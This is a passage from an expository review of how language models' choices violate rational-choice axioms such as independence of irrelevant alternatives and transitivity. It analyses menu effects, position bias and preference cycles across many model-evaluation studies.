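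Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice, so the measured shift would rarely be exactly zero even if C had no effect. Rajput and colleagues corrected for this by running every menu twice. Let v₂ and v₃ be the noise variances for the menus of two and three options. The square of the measured shift is then, on average, the square of the true shift plus v₂ + v₃. The difference between two runs of the same menu, d, has an average square of 2v₂ or 2v₃. Subtracting half of the two squared differences therefore removes the noise:

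corrected square = (measured shift)² − (d₂² + d₃²) / 2

The typical shift in the table is the square root of this quantity's average over the texts. The average shift keeps its sign, and a positive value means the odds moved toward the correct label.

| Added option | Typical shift, bank messages | Typical shift, assistant requests | Average shift, both | Share received, bank messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
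| Label from an unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Label similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Label similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

All ten typical shifts are statistically significant. The noise in the same measurements was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Adding the unrelated label violates IIA most clearly, since Jev almost never gave that label any probability. The average shift from adding it is much smaller than the typical shift because the odds moved towards the correct label on some texts and away from it on others.

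Adding a label similar to B took probability mainly from B, just as a new blue bus takes riders mainly from a red one. But adding a label similar to A did not detectably lower A's probability, although a simple similarity effect predicts that it would. Rajput and colleagues also count the result for B as evidence against an attraction effect, but it is a weak test because the added label, unlike a decoy, is not clearly worse than B.

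Most of these shifts were too small to change the answer. Across all 1,000 bank messages, Jev's top choice changed for 5% to 6% when an unrelated, random or similar label was added, and for 15% when a paraphrase was added, compared with 1% between identical requests. Some of the changes in the paraphrase case were presumably switches to the paraphrase itself.

### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

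Two theories of choice differ on what happens when a paraphrase of B is added to a choice between A and B. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase has the same strength as B and takes share from A and B in proportion to what each had. Under elimination by aspects, which Tversky published in 1972, a person picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option is left. The paraphrase has all of B's features, so it survives whenever B does. A's chances therefore stay the same, and B and its paraphrase split B's original share.

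| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.66 | 0.34 | |
| Luce's rule predicts | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev's average probabilities | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

When a paraphrase of B is added, Luce's rule predicts no change in the log-odds of A over B, while elimination by aspects predicts an increase of ln 2, or 0.69. The actual increase was 0.37, about half of that. For the log-odds of A over B and its paraphrase combined, Luce's rule predicts a change of −0.69 and elimination by aspects predicts none. The actual change was −0.11. Rajput and colleagues had set a criterion in advance for declaring either theory the winner. Neither theory met it, so they called the result intermediate.

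The evidence against Luce's rule is stronger than that verdict suggests. Under either theory, a paraphrase that describes the text less well than B should receive a smaller share, which could explain why it took only a third of their combined share instead of half. But the result still conflicts with Luce's rule, which keeps the odds between A and B fixed however weak the paraphrase is. If the paraphrase had about half of B's strength, as the final shares imply, Luce's rule would put the correct label at 0.56, not 0.64.

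### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues then lengthened the list to as many as 255 options. When they padded it with unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they added labels from the same set, and unrelated ones once those ran out, the typical shift reached 0.80 nats. A shift of 1 nat would raise a probability of 70% to 86% or lower it to 46%. A bank that acts automatically whenever Jev's probability reaches 70% would therefore need a new threshold each time it changed its list of labels.

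Long lists of unrelated labels also shifted the odds against the correct label on average. At 255 options, the shift was 0.31 nats, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

Jev accepts several questions about a text in one request. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions changed the average probability of A by less than 0.0006, so the extra text alone doesn't explain these shifts. Only options within the same question affected one another. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes a question's options together, but they had no access to its internals.

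Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open decision model in which the options' representations attend to one another before each option is scored. They used messages that another language model had written and labelled. For each message, they kept the correct label and one randomly chosen rival fixed while adding other options one at a time. With each doubling of the list, the gap between the two fixed options' scores grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version of Laya and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version they had trained further. The further-trained version divides its raw scores by 5 before applying softmax, so the log-odds between the two options' probabilities grew by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats.

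The developers built another source of menu effects into the released version. It divides raw scores by 1.91 when there are two options and by 1.00 when there are six to ten. A score gap of 3.6 therefore gives odds of about 7 to 1 with two options and 37 to 1 with six to ten, even if the options don't influence one another. Khan and colleagues used raw scores to exclude this effect.

Adding options raised the odds of the correct label over its rival in Laya, whereas adding long lists of unrelated labels lowered them in Jev. Several differences between the tests might explain this. The rival was the most tempting wrong label in Jev but a random one in Laya, and Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to either label.

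They also asked Laya to choose between the correct label and each rival separately. These pairwise choices predicted Laya's accuracy on the full list much better than its confidence. The share of cases in which the correct label beat every rival was within 4.7 points of that accuracy. But when they combined the pairwise odds by Luce's rule, the predicted probability of the correct label was off by 9 to 23 points on average.

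### Scoring each option on its own

One way to reduce the effect is to ask a separate yes/no question about each option, such as whether a message is about a lost card. With Jev, this almost eliminated the effect, as adding options moved the ratio between two labels' yes-probabilities by at most 0.02 nats. However, the label with the highest yes-probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary answer. The gap was wider with 128 options, where the yes/no method was correct 69.3% of the time and the ordinary answer 84.9%. This is probably because a yes/no question doesn't let the model compare labels, and several related labels may all deserve a fairly confident yes.

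Models can score options separately without losing accuracy. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained small models of 32 million parameters to read the options either together or separately. The models that read them separately scored 2.8 to 5.8 points higher on a scale corrected for guessing. This advantage appeared only when training started from a model that could already score one candidate against one query, and it required 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model. Jev's lower accuracy may therefore come more from how its developers trained it for yes/no questions than from separate scoring itself.

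Rajput and colleagues also tested two open models, Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, on the contested texts. They describe Kev-4B as scoring each option independently. They gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base a prompt listing all the options and recorded the probability of each label.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.56 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
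| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

Kev came closest to satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which holds when adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, but it lost the most accuracy as the list of options grew. Fixed odds are useful for comparing probabilities across menus, but they do not make a model better at finding the right answer.

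Kev may not score each option independently. Li and Wang describe it as reading the options in context, and about 17% of its answers changed when they reordered the options, which should not happen with independent scoring. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. The Jev study measured the nearly constant odds directly, so that result does not depend on which description is correct.

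Another repair, *Runoff*, combines both ways of reading (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026, *Consider, Then Choose*). The model first scores each option alone and keeps the leading few, usually at least three. It then compares these finalists side by side, with each finalist appearing once in every position. With 20 options, Runoff was right 73.8% of the time on average in two open models, against 73.0% for a single ordinary listing, and shuffling the options never changed its answer. Runoff should also prevent many menu effects, because an option eliminated in the first step can't influence the comparison between the finalists. But a third finalist with a similar score could still shift the odds between the other two. Huang and colleagues tested Runoff by shuffling options, but didn't test the effect of adding new ones.

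### Strength of preference in portfolio choices

Unlike a label, which can be right or wrong, a choice between a safe investment and a riskier one with a higher return is partly a matter of taste. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to make such choices between portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Seven of the models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, had open weights. The other five included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

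Buchanan and Foster begin with an equivalence that economists have used to model people's choices since the 1970s. Adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, scaled by the temperature, to each option's score and picking the highest total gives exactly the softmax choice probabilities. Economists have to infer people's scores from their choices, but researchers can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

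They then used six diagnostics to check whether the scores behave like stable preferences. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Diagnostic | Requirement | Range over the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
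| Transitivity | Preferences over three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Improving a worse portfolio gradually until it is the better one passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| IIA | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The IIA score for one comparison is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds after adding the third portfolio to the menu. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of 3. Gemma 4 averaged 0.122, the score for a single change by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of less than 1.2. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.503 and GPT-4o scored 0.301.

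The contrast between the diagnostics comes partly from how they work. Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend only on which option the model prefers, or on whether that preference reverses. Reflexivity and IIA depend on how strong the preference is, so they detect changes that the others would miss. A model whose odds fell from 100:1 to 10:1 would score about 0.18 on IIA while still preferring the same portfolio.

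Buchanan and Foster suggest that IIA and reflexivity fail together because sensitivity to position also makes a model's odds more likely to shift when an option is added. Their scores only weakly support this. Across the twelve models, the two diagnostics correlate at about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, whereas Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. Buchanan and Foster also corrected the IIA test for position, which should have removed any constant preference for one place in the list.

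The scale of a model's scores also seems to affect its IIA score. Among the twelve models, Gemma 4's scores responded most strongly to differences in return and Llama 3.1 8B's responded least, and these two had the worst and best IIA scores, respectively. Doubling all of a model's score gaps also doubles any shift caused by an extra option, so its IIA score falls even though its ranking of the options stays the same.

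An added option reverses a preference only if the shift is larger than the existing gap, which helps to explain why strength of preference moved more than ranking. Buchanan and Foster's results on position, another irrelevant feature, support this. When one of two portfolios had both more return and less risk, the gap averaged 6.1 nats in the open-weight models, and no model followed position instead of content when the two were swapped. When the choice involved a trade-off, the gap averaged 4.2 nats and position determined 14% of the choices. For portfolios of nearly equal value to the model, the figures were 1.8 nats and 42%.

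The third portfolio in the IIA test was worse than both others, so it did not favour one of them as a decoy does. In the hiring experiments, adding a candidate who was worse than both others made little difference to which one the models picked. The portfolio results suggest that such an option can greatly shift the odds between the other two even when it seldom changes the choice.

Training can reduce the problem, but training a model to choose consistently from pairs may not be enough. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk by matching the gaps between its scores to a utility function. The resulting models followed that function almost perfectly when choosing between two portfolios, but their IIA scores were only 0.587 and 0.355, compared with 0.920 for the original model. The scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948 after the researchers added a penalty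 for changes in the odds when a third portfolio appeared, along with several other consistency penalties.

### Film recommendations and Sen's conditions

The economist Amartya Sen described two conditions for consistent choice that don't involve probabilities. The contraction condition, alpha, requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still includes it. Morgenbesser's order violates alpha because he picks blueberry pie only when cherry is also available. Regularity is the probabilistic version of alpha. The expansion condition, beta, requires that if two films tie for best on a short list, either both or neither are top choices when more films are added.

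In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on recommendations built from a database of film ratings. The models violated alpha in 37% to 65% of cases and IIA in 30% to 59%, but transitivity in only 5% to 13% and beta in 4% to 6%. Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent when comparing pairs than when choosing from larger sets.

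Random choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three films, since two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices are cycles. It would violate alpha half the time when a menu shrinks from three films to two. The models did far better than chance on transitivity but not clearly better on alpha, which supports Upadhyay's conclusion. The low rate for beta is harder to interpret because the condition applies only when there is a tie.

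### When the options are values

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between moral principles or between outcomes it might bring about. The mechanism should still apply, because a model processes a list of values in a prompt the same way it processes a list of labels. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for instance, removing a rarely chosen answer from a question about the importance of family shifted the probabilities of the other answers.

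The size of the effect might be quite different for values. Menu effects are most likely to change a model's answer in dilemmas where it has no strong leaning. A model that favours protecting a user's privacy over a stranger's safety by 60 to 40 has log-odds of 0.41, so a shift of 0.5 nats the other way would reverse its preference. At 95 to 5, the log-odds are 2.9, and even the 1-nat shift that Jev showed with 255 options would leave the preference intact.

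Choices between values also have no answer key. With bank messages, a researcher can check whether an added label pushed the model towards the correct answer or away from it. If an added option changes the odds between privacy and safety, neither menu obviously reveals the model's real preference, and the new option may even have given the model a good reason to change. Suppose the model can keep a user's secret or warn a stranger, and the researcher adds the option of asking the user for permission to give the warning. This option might reasonably attract more choices from one side than from the other, as the blue bus does. A cleaner test would add an option with no bearing on the dilemma, such as recommending a recipe. If the odds between keeping the secret and giving the warning still moved, as Jev's did when an unrelated label was added, overlap between the options could not explain the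 change.

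## Counting cycles in model preferences

Researchers test transitivity by offering two options at a time, which avoids the effects of adding an option to the menu. They take three options, called a triad, and ask a model to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. The cycle rate is the share of triads in which the answers form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model's cycle rate can vary widely depending on how many times the researcher asks each question and the order in which the options appear.

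### Cycles from noise

As with the film recommendations, random answers give cycles in a quarter of triads, which is the rate to expect from a model with no preferences at all. But zero is too strict a standard for a model whose answers vary. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but picks A over B only 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 95%. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If the researcher asks each question once, the chance of a cycle is the sum of the chances of its two directions:

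P(cycle) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) + P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

= 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.05

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Loosely held ranking | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 17% |
| The example above | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Firmly held ranking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2% |

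The last three choosers have the same ranking, and their cycle rates differ only because their answers vary by different amounts. A newer model may therefore have a lower cycle rate than an older one just because its answers vary less, even if its preferences fit a ranking no better.

Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer removes most of this noise. In the example, the rate drops from 5% to about 0.1%. Triads of very different options also contain few noise cycles, because a model will rarely change its answer when choosing between, say, a free holiday and a broken leg. Tversky, by contrast, used gambles that were hard to tell apart.

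### Cycles from position bias

A model can also produce cycles without any randomness. Suppose a model always picks the first option and is shown A–B, B–C and C–A, once each. It picks A, then B, then C, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the last pair had appeared as A–C, the model would have picked A, and its answers would have fitted the ranking A, B, C. Position bias can therefore create a cycle, or make a model with no preferences look consistent. If the researcher randomises the order of each pair, this model produces cycles in a quarter of triads, the same rate as choosing by coin flip.

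Most models are less extreme. In Buchanan and Foster's study of portfolio choices, position mattered mainly when the choice was close. GPT-4o scored 0.009 out of 1 for treating identical portfolios alike, but 1.000 for transitivity.

Researchers usually correct for position by averaging over both orders. This leaves the always-first model at exactly 50% on each pair, so they have to decide how to treat ties. Counting ties as indifference gives no cycles, whereas breaking them at random brings back the 25%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with models that compare two answers to a prompt. Averaging reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for stronger judges but can increase it for weak ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, position affected at least one comparison in the triad for more than 96% of prompts, and averaging left many near-ties.

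### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known cycle count comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 18 open and five proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concerned the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concerned the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. Each prompt listed two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the model to reply with "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and pooled the answers from both orders of the two outcomes.

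Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, then added mostly pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons. They fitted a Thurstonian model and used it to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for more capable language models.

The paper measures transitivity by drawing triads at random and computing the probability of a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose, and it was below 1% in the largest models. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triads, so the largest models' answers do largely fit a ranking. But it is hard to say how much noise the figure includes. The paper refers readers to its Appendix C for the method, but that appendix contains only checks on whether the fitted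 utilities survive changes of language, wording and labels. It doesn't explain whether a preference means one sampled answer or the majority of all the answers to a pair. The difference matters because a chooser with a 5% cycle rate on single answers would have almost no cycles on majorities of 20.

The trend has a similar ambiguity. The more capable models also gave firmer answers, picking the same outcome more consistently across samples and orders. As the table above shows, firmer answers lower the cycle rate even when the ranking stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably treat firmness as a sign of coherence in its own right, but fewer cycles and firmer answers are then not independent evidence of coherence.

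Pooling both orders also removes position bias from the count. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car. It took the money in either order when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, and the car when they lowered it to 1,000 dollars. In many models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers also predicted new choices much better than utilities fitted without pooling. The car example is good evidence that position bias determines the answer when a model values the options about equally. The better predictions are weaker evidence that the bias expresses indifference, because averaging would cancel a constant bias either way.

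### Models that must do what they choose

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the model read two questions, named its preferred question on the first line of its reply, and then answered that question. The 200 questions fell into ten categories. Nine came from the question-and-answer site Quora and included troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. The tenth consisted of questions written to elicit the kind of essay that models produce when they can write about anything.

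In another experiment, each model chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations, and began the one it chose. Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but did not tell the models this beforehand.

Each model compared 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of occupational tasks, which form 2,400 and 1,680 triads. A triad counted as a cycle if the model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each pair apparently received a single answer at temperature 1, with the order randomised, so these counts include both noise and position bias, unlike a count that pools both orders.

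Cycles were nevertheless rarer in more capable models on both the questions and the occupational tasks. On the questions, the frequency of cycles had a correlation of −0.67 with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none. Six other measures, including release date and scores on a hard science exam, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. On the occupational tasks, the same six measures gave weaker correlations, from −0.41 to −0.63.

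Some models had strong position biases. After allowing for the content of the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two occupational tasks by odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias exceeded about 3 to 1. On the questions, the correlation across the remaining 14 models was −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43 and no longer significant. On the occupational tasks, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the trend on the occupational tasks.

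They still consider the results for all 20 models more representative. In their view, a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or inconsistent preferences. That is fair if the question is how consistently a model will act, since a user lists the options in one order and gets one answer. It is less convincing as a claim about what the model prefers. Suppose the always-first model sees the three pairs from the earlier example reversed, as B–A, C–B and A–C. It now picks B over A, C over B and A over C. This is the same cycle in reverse, and no set of preferences among the options themselves could explain both results.

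The results on position bias also link the trend to reasoning. All six models that Wang and colleagues removed from the question analysis had answered without reasoning first. Models that could reason favoured one position by average odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 for the others. On the occupational tasks, the odds were 1.8 to 1 and 11 to 1. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found strong bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the six least capable models all ran without reasoning, and the six most capable all ran with it or could turn it on. The fall in cycles might therefore be due as much to reasoning as to general capability.

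### Tversky's gambles

No one would expect cycles among outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles that psychologists had designed to produce cycles. Three sets of five gambles came from Tversky, and two more sets, built on the same plan, came from a 2014 experiment. The researchers tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, half of them base models (pretrained only) and half tuned for chat or instructions.

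The models had to give their choice of gamble as a single token. Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, with ten random seeds. The formats varied in how the prize was written and whether the chance appeared as a fraction or a percentage. This gave 20 answers for each pair in each format, and 60,000 choices in total. The researchers stated the chances as numbers, which Tversky had avoided, so a model could in principle have worked out the expected values.

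They then compared two forms of transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, with a hypothesis that put no limits on the choice probabilities. The mixture model allows any mixture of transitive rankings, as in the example of the professor's meeting places. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Ten models, five sets, six formats and two forms of transitivity gave 600 Bayes factors. Song and colleagues counted a violation when the unlimited hypothesis predicted the data more than about three times as well as the transitive one.

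They found only 11 violations, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. Only the violation of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence of a cycle in a model's majority choices. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60% violates the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 exceeds 1, but its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. Seven of the 11 violations came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the format with percentages and dollar signs.

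All 11 came from tuned models, and Song and colleagues suggest that tuning may have caused them. But the base models may have produced no violations because they had no preferences among the gambles. A base model that answers at random, or always names the first gamble, averages 50% on every pair once the two orders are combined. This satisfies both forms of transitivity, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. A model can violate them only if it has fairly strong preferences.

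### Reasoning before answering

A model that calculates one number for each option and picks the higher one cannot produce a cycle, as long as each option's number stays the same across comparisons. Reasoning gives a model room to calculate these numbers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several small open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3, with and without reasoning. Reasoning consistently improved compliance with a set of four axioms, one of which was transitivity. With reasoning on, the models also tended to maximise expected gains even when the prompt did not tell them to, which fits the explanation that reasoning helps them calculate a number for each option.

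Part of the improvement may again come from weaker position effects. Tak and colleagues also tested completeness, another of the four axioms, by asking the same question with the options in both orders and counting a changed answer as a violation. A model could therefore raise its overall score by becoming less sensitive to order, even if its cycle rate stayed the same.

Their transitivity test covered moral as well as economic choices, and the model could answer "Indifferent". One moral triad consists of telling a lie that saves a person's life, telling the truth with the result that a person dies, and staying silent with the same result. This is an easy test because a model that ranks the lie above both alternatives cannot produce a cycle, however it ranks the other two. A triad of options closer in moral weight would reveal more.

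### Newer models

A ranking also describes the choices of more recent models well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The choices also passed the paper's transitivity checks.

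More capable models are not always more consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which systematically varies the content of the statements, reports that with reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests models as judges of long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for the newer Gemini 2.5. Both comparisons are reasons not to assume that a given model is more transitive than its predecessor, though neither refutes a correlation across 20 models.

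### Cycles among moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test on values in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each prompt described violations of two different principles, in one sentence each, and asked which was morally worse. The violations came in six levels of severity, as rated by people, and every pair appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

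Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning because they read the probabilities of the answer tokens "1" and "2" directly. They did not sample answers, so sampling noise cannot produce a cycle in these data. They also analysed each option order separately, so the results still include position bias.

| Requirement for a set of 21 choices | Sets that met it, out of 60 | GPT-5.2, out of 12 |
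|---|---|---|
| One ranking fits, with every pair at 50% or more | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking fits, with every pair at 90% or more | 8 | 6 |
| A mixture of rankings fits | 13 | 5 |

Of the 60 sets, 24 contained at least one cycle. This 40% is not directly comparable with a rate below 1%, because seven principles form 35 triads and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If each triad independently had a 1.4% chance of being a cycle, about 40% of the sets would fail. The actual rate per triad was probably higher, because cycles tend to share options and so occur together. Coin flips would produce a set with no cycles only about once in 400 sets, so even these models' choices were far from random.

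Swapping the order of the two situations made a large difference. Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two orders for each model and level of severity. Each result was a ranking or, where no ranking fitted, a list of cycles. The results differed in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable of the five models, but its results matched in only three of six cases.

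They then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as studies of model values often do. The averages for four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, which is also where most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did.

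Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, and it can affect any cycle count that pools answers. Averaging over the two orders is justified because it removes a bias unrelated to the options. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to defend, since a model might sensibly weigh loyalty against liberty differently when the violations differ. They did both at once, so their results don't show how many of the 24 failures would have remained if they had averaged only over order. The rankings also need careful interpretation, because people had rated the violation of physical care as more severe than that of loyalty in every set. A model might therefore put physical care first because of how bad the example was and not because of the principle.

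Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) come closer to separating the effects of presentation order from preference in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They varied the wording, order and labels, then repeated the analysis within a single wording and order. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity remained significant for every model and task.

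Some violations of the strong form were also cycles. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues attribute such patterns to several transitive rankings operating in the same model.

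## Why cycles arise: random noise or several rankings at once

GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman has at least three possible explanations. The model may have one ranking and give noisy answers. It may switch between several rankings, each consistent. Or it may compare different pairs on different attributes, as Tversky's hiring rule does. For example, it might compare the two men by occupation but a man and a woman by sex or age.

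Asking a model each question many times can help distinguish these explanations. If the model has one ranking and usually follows it, its majority answers will fit that ranking and the cycle will disappear. If it switches between rankings, its majority answers can still form a cycle, but only a fairly weak one. If it compares different pairs on different attributes, it can produce the same cycle every time.

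Noise is a more natural explanation for small variations in answers than for large ones. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) points out that if the variation is noise, a person who chooses A over B about half the time must have a very high error rate. In one earlier study of human choices, noise could explain the cycles only if error rates could exceed 25%.

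### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described how voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce majority preferences that run in a circle. The same can happen within a single chooser, as with the professor's three meeting places. Suppose a model has three rankings of A, B and C and uses each a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
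|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B, and uses each equally often. Every answer follows from the ranking in use, but over many questions the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Take any one ranking, score 1 if it puts A above B, add 1 if it puts B above C, and subtract 1 if it puts A above C. The total is never more than 1, because a ranking that earns both points must also put A above C. The average over any mixture of rankings therefore obeys the same limit, the triangle inequality against which Regenwetter and colleagues checked human choices:

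P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

Here P(AB) is the probability that A beats B. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. Then P(AC) is 0.4 and the left side is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a mixture of rankings can produce this cycle. If each probability is 0.8, the left side is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, so no mixture of rankings can produce the cycle. Condorcet's example is exactly at the limit. In general, the three winning rates around a cycle can average at most two-thirds, because every ranking contradicts at least one of the three preferences.

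A cycle within the limit doesn't have to come from a mixture of rankings. A chooser who follows a fixed cycle 20% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise would also produce rates of 0.6.

Lowering the temperature can push a cycle past the limit of what a mixture of rankings can explain. If a model answers with a single token, a probability of 0.6 at T = 1 becomes 0.88 at T = 0.2. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found a shift of this kind in 20 open models choosing between gambles. On average, a mixture fitted 25.2 of the 30 tests per model at T = 0.2 and 28.1 at T = 2. They attribute the rise to higher temperatures pushing every probability towards one half.

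### The rankings found in seven open models

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models switch between rankings. They asked seven models each question repeatedly under eight conditions, which combined four wordings with both orders of the options. In the joke task, for instance, they told the model in two of the wordings that it was a professional comedian.

They first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. They ordered the 50 items by average win rate and measured how far each set of three, i, j and k in that order, fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

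shortfall = max(0, max(P(ij), P(jk)) − P(ik))

In the earlier example, with win rates of 70%, 80% and 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The strong-transitivity deficit is the average shortfall over all such triads.

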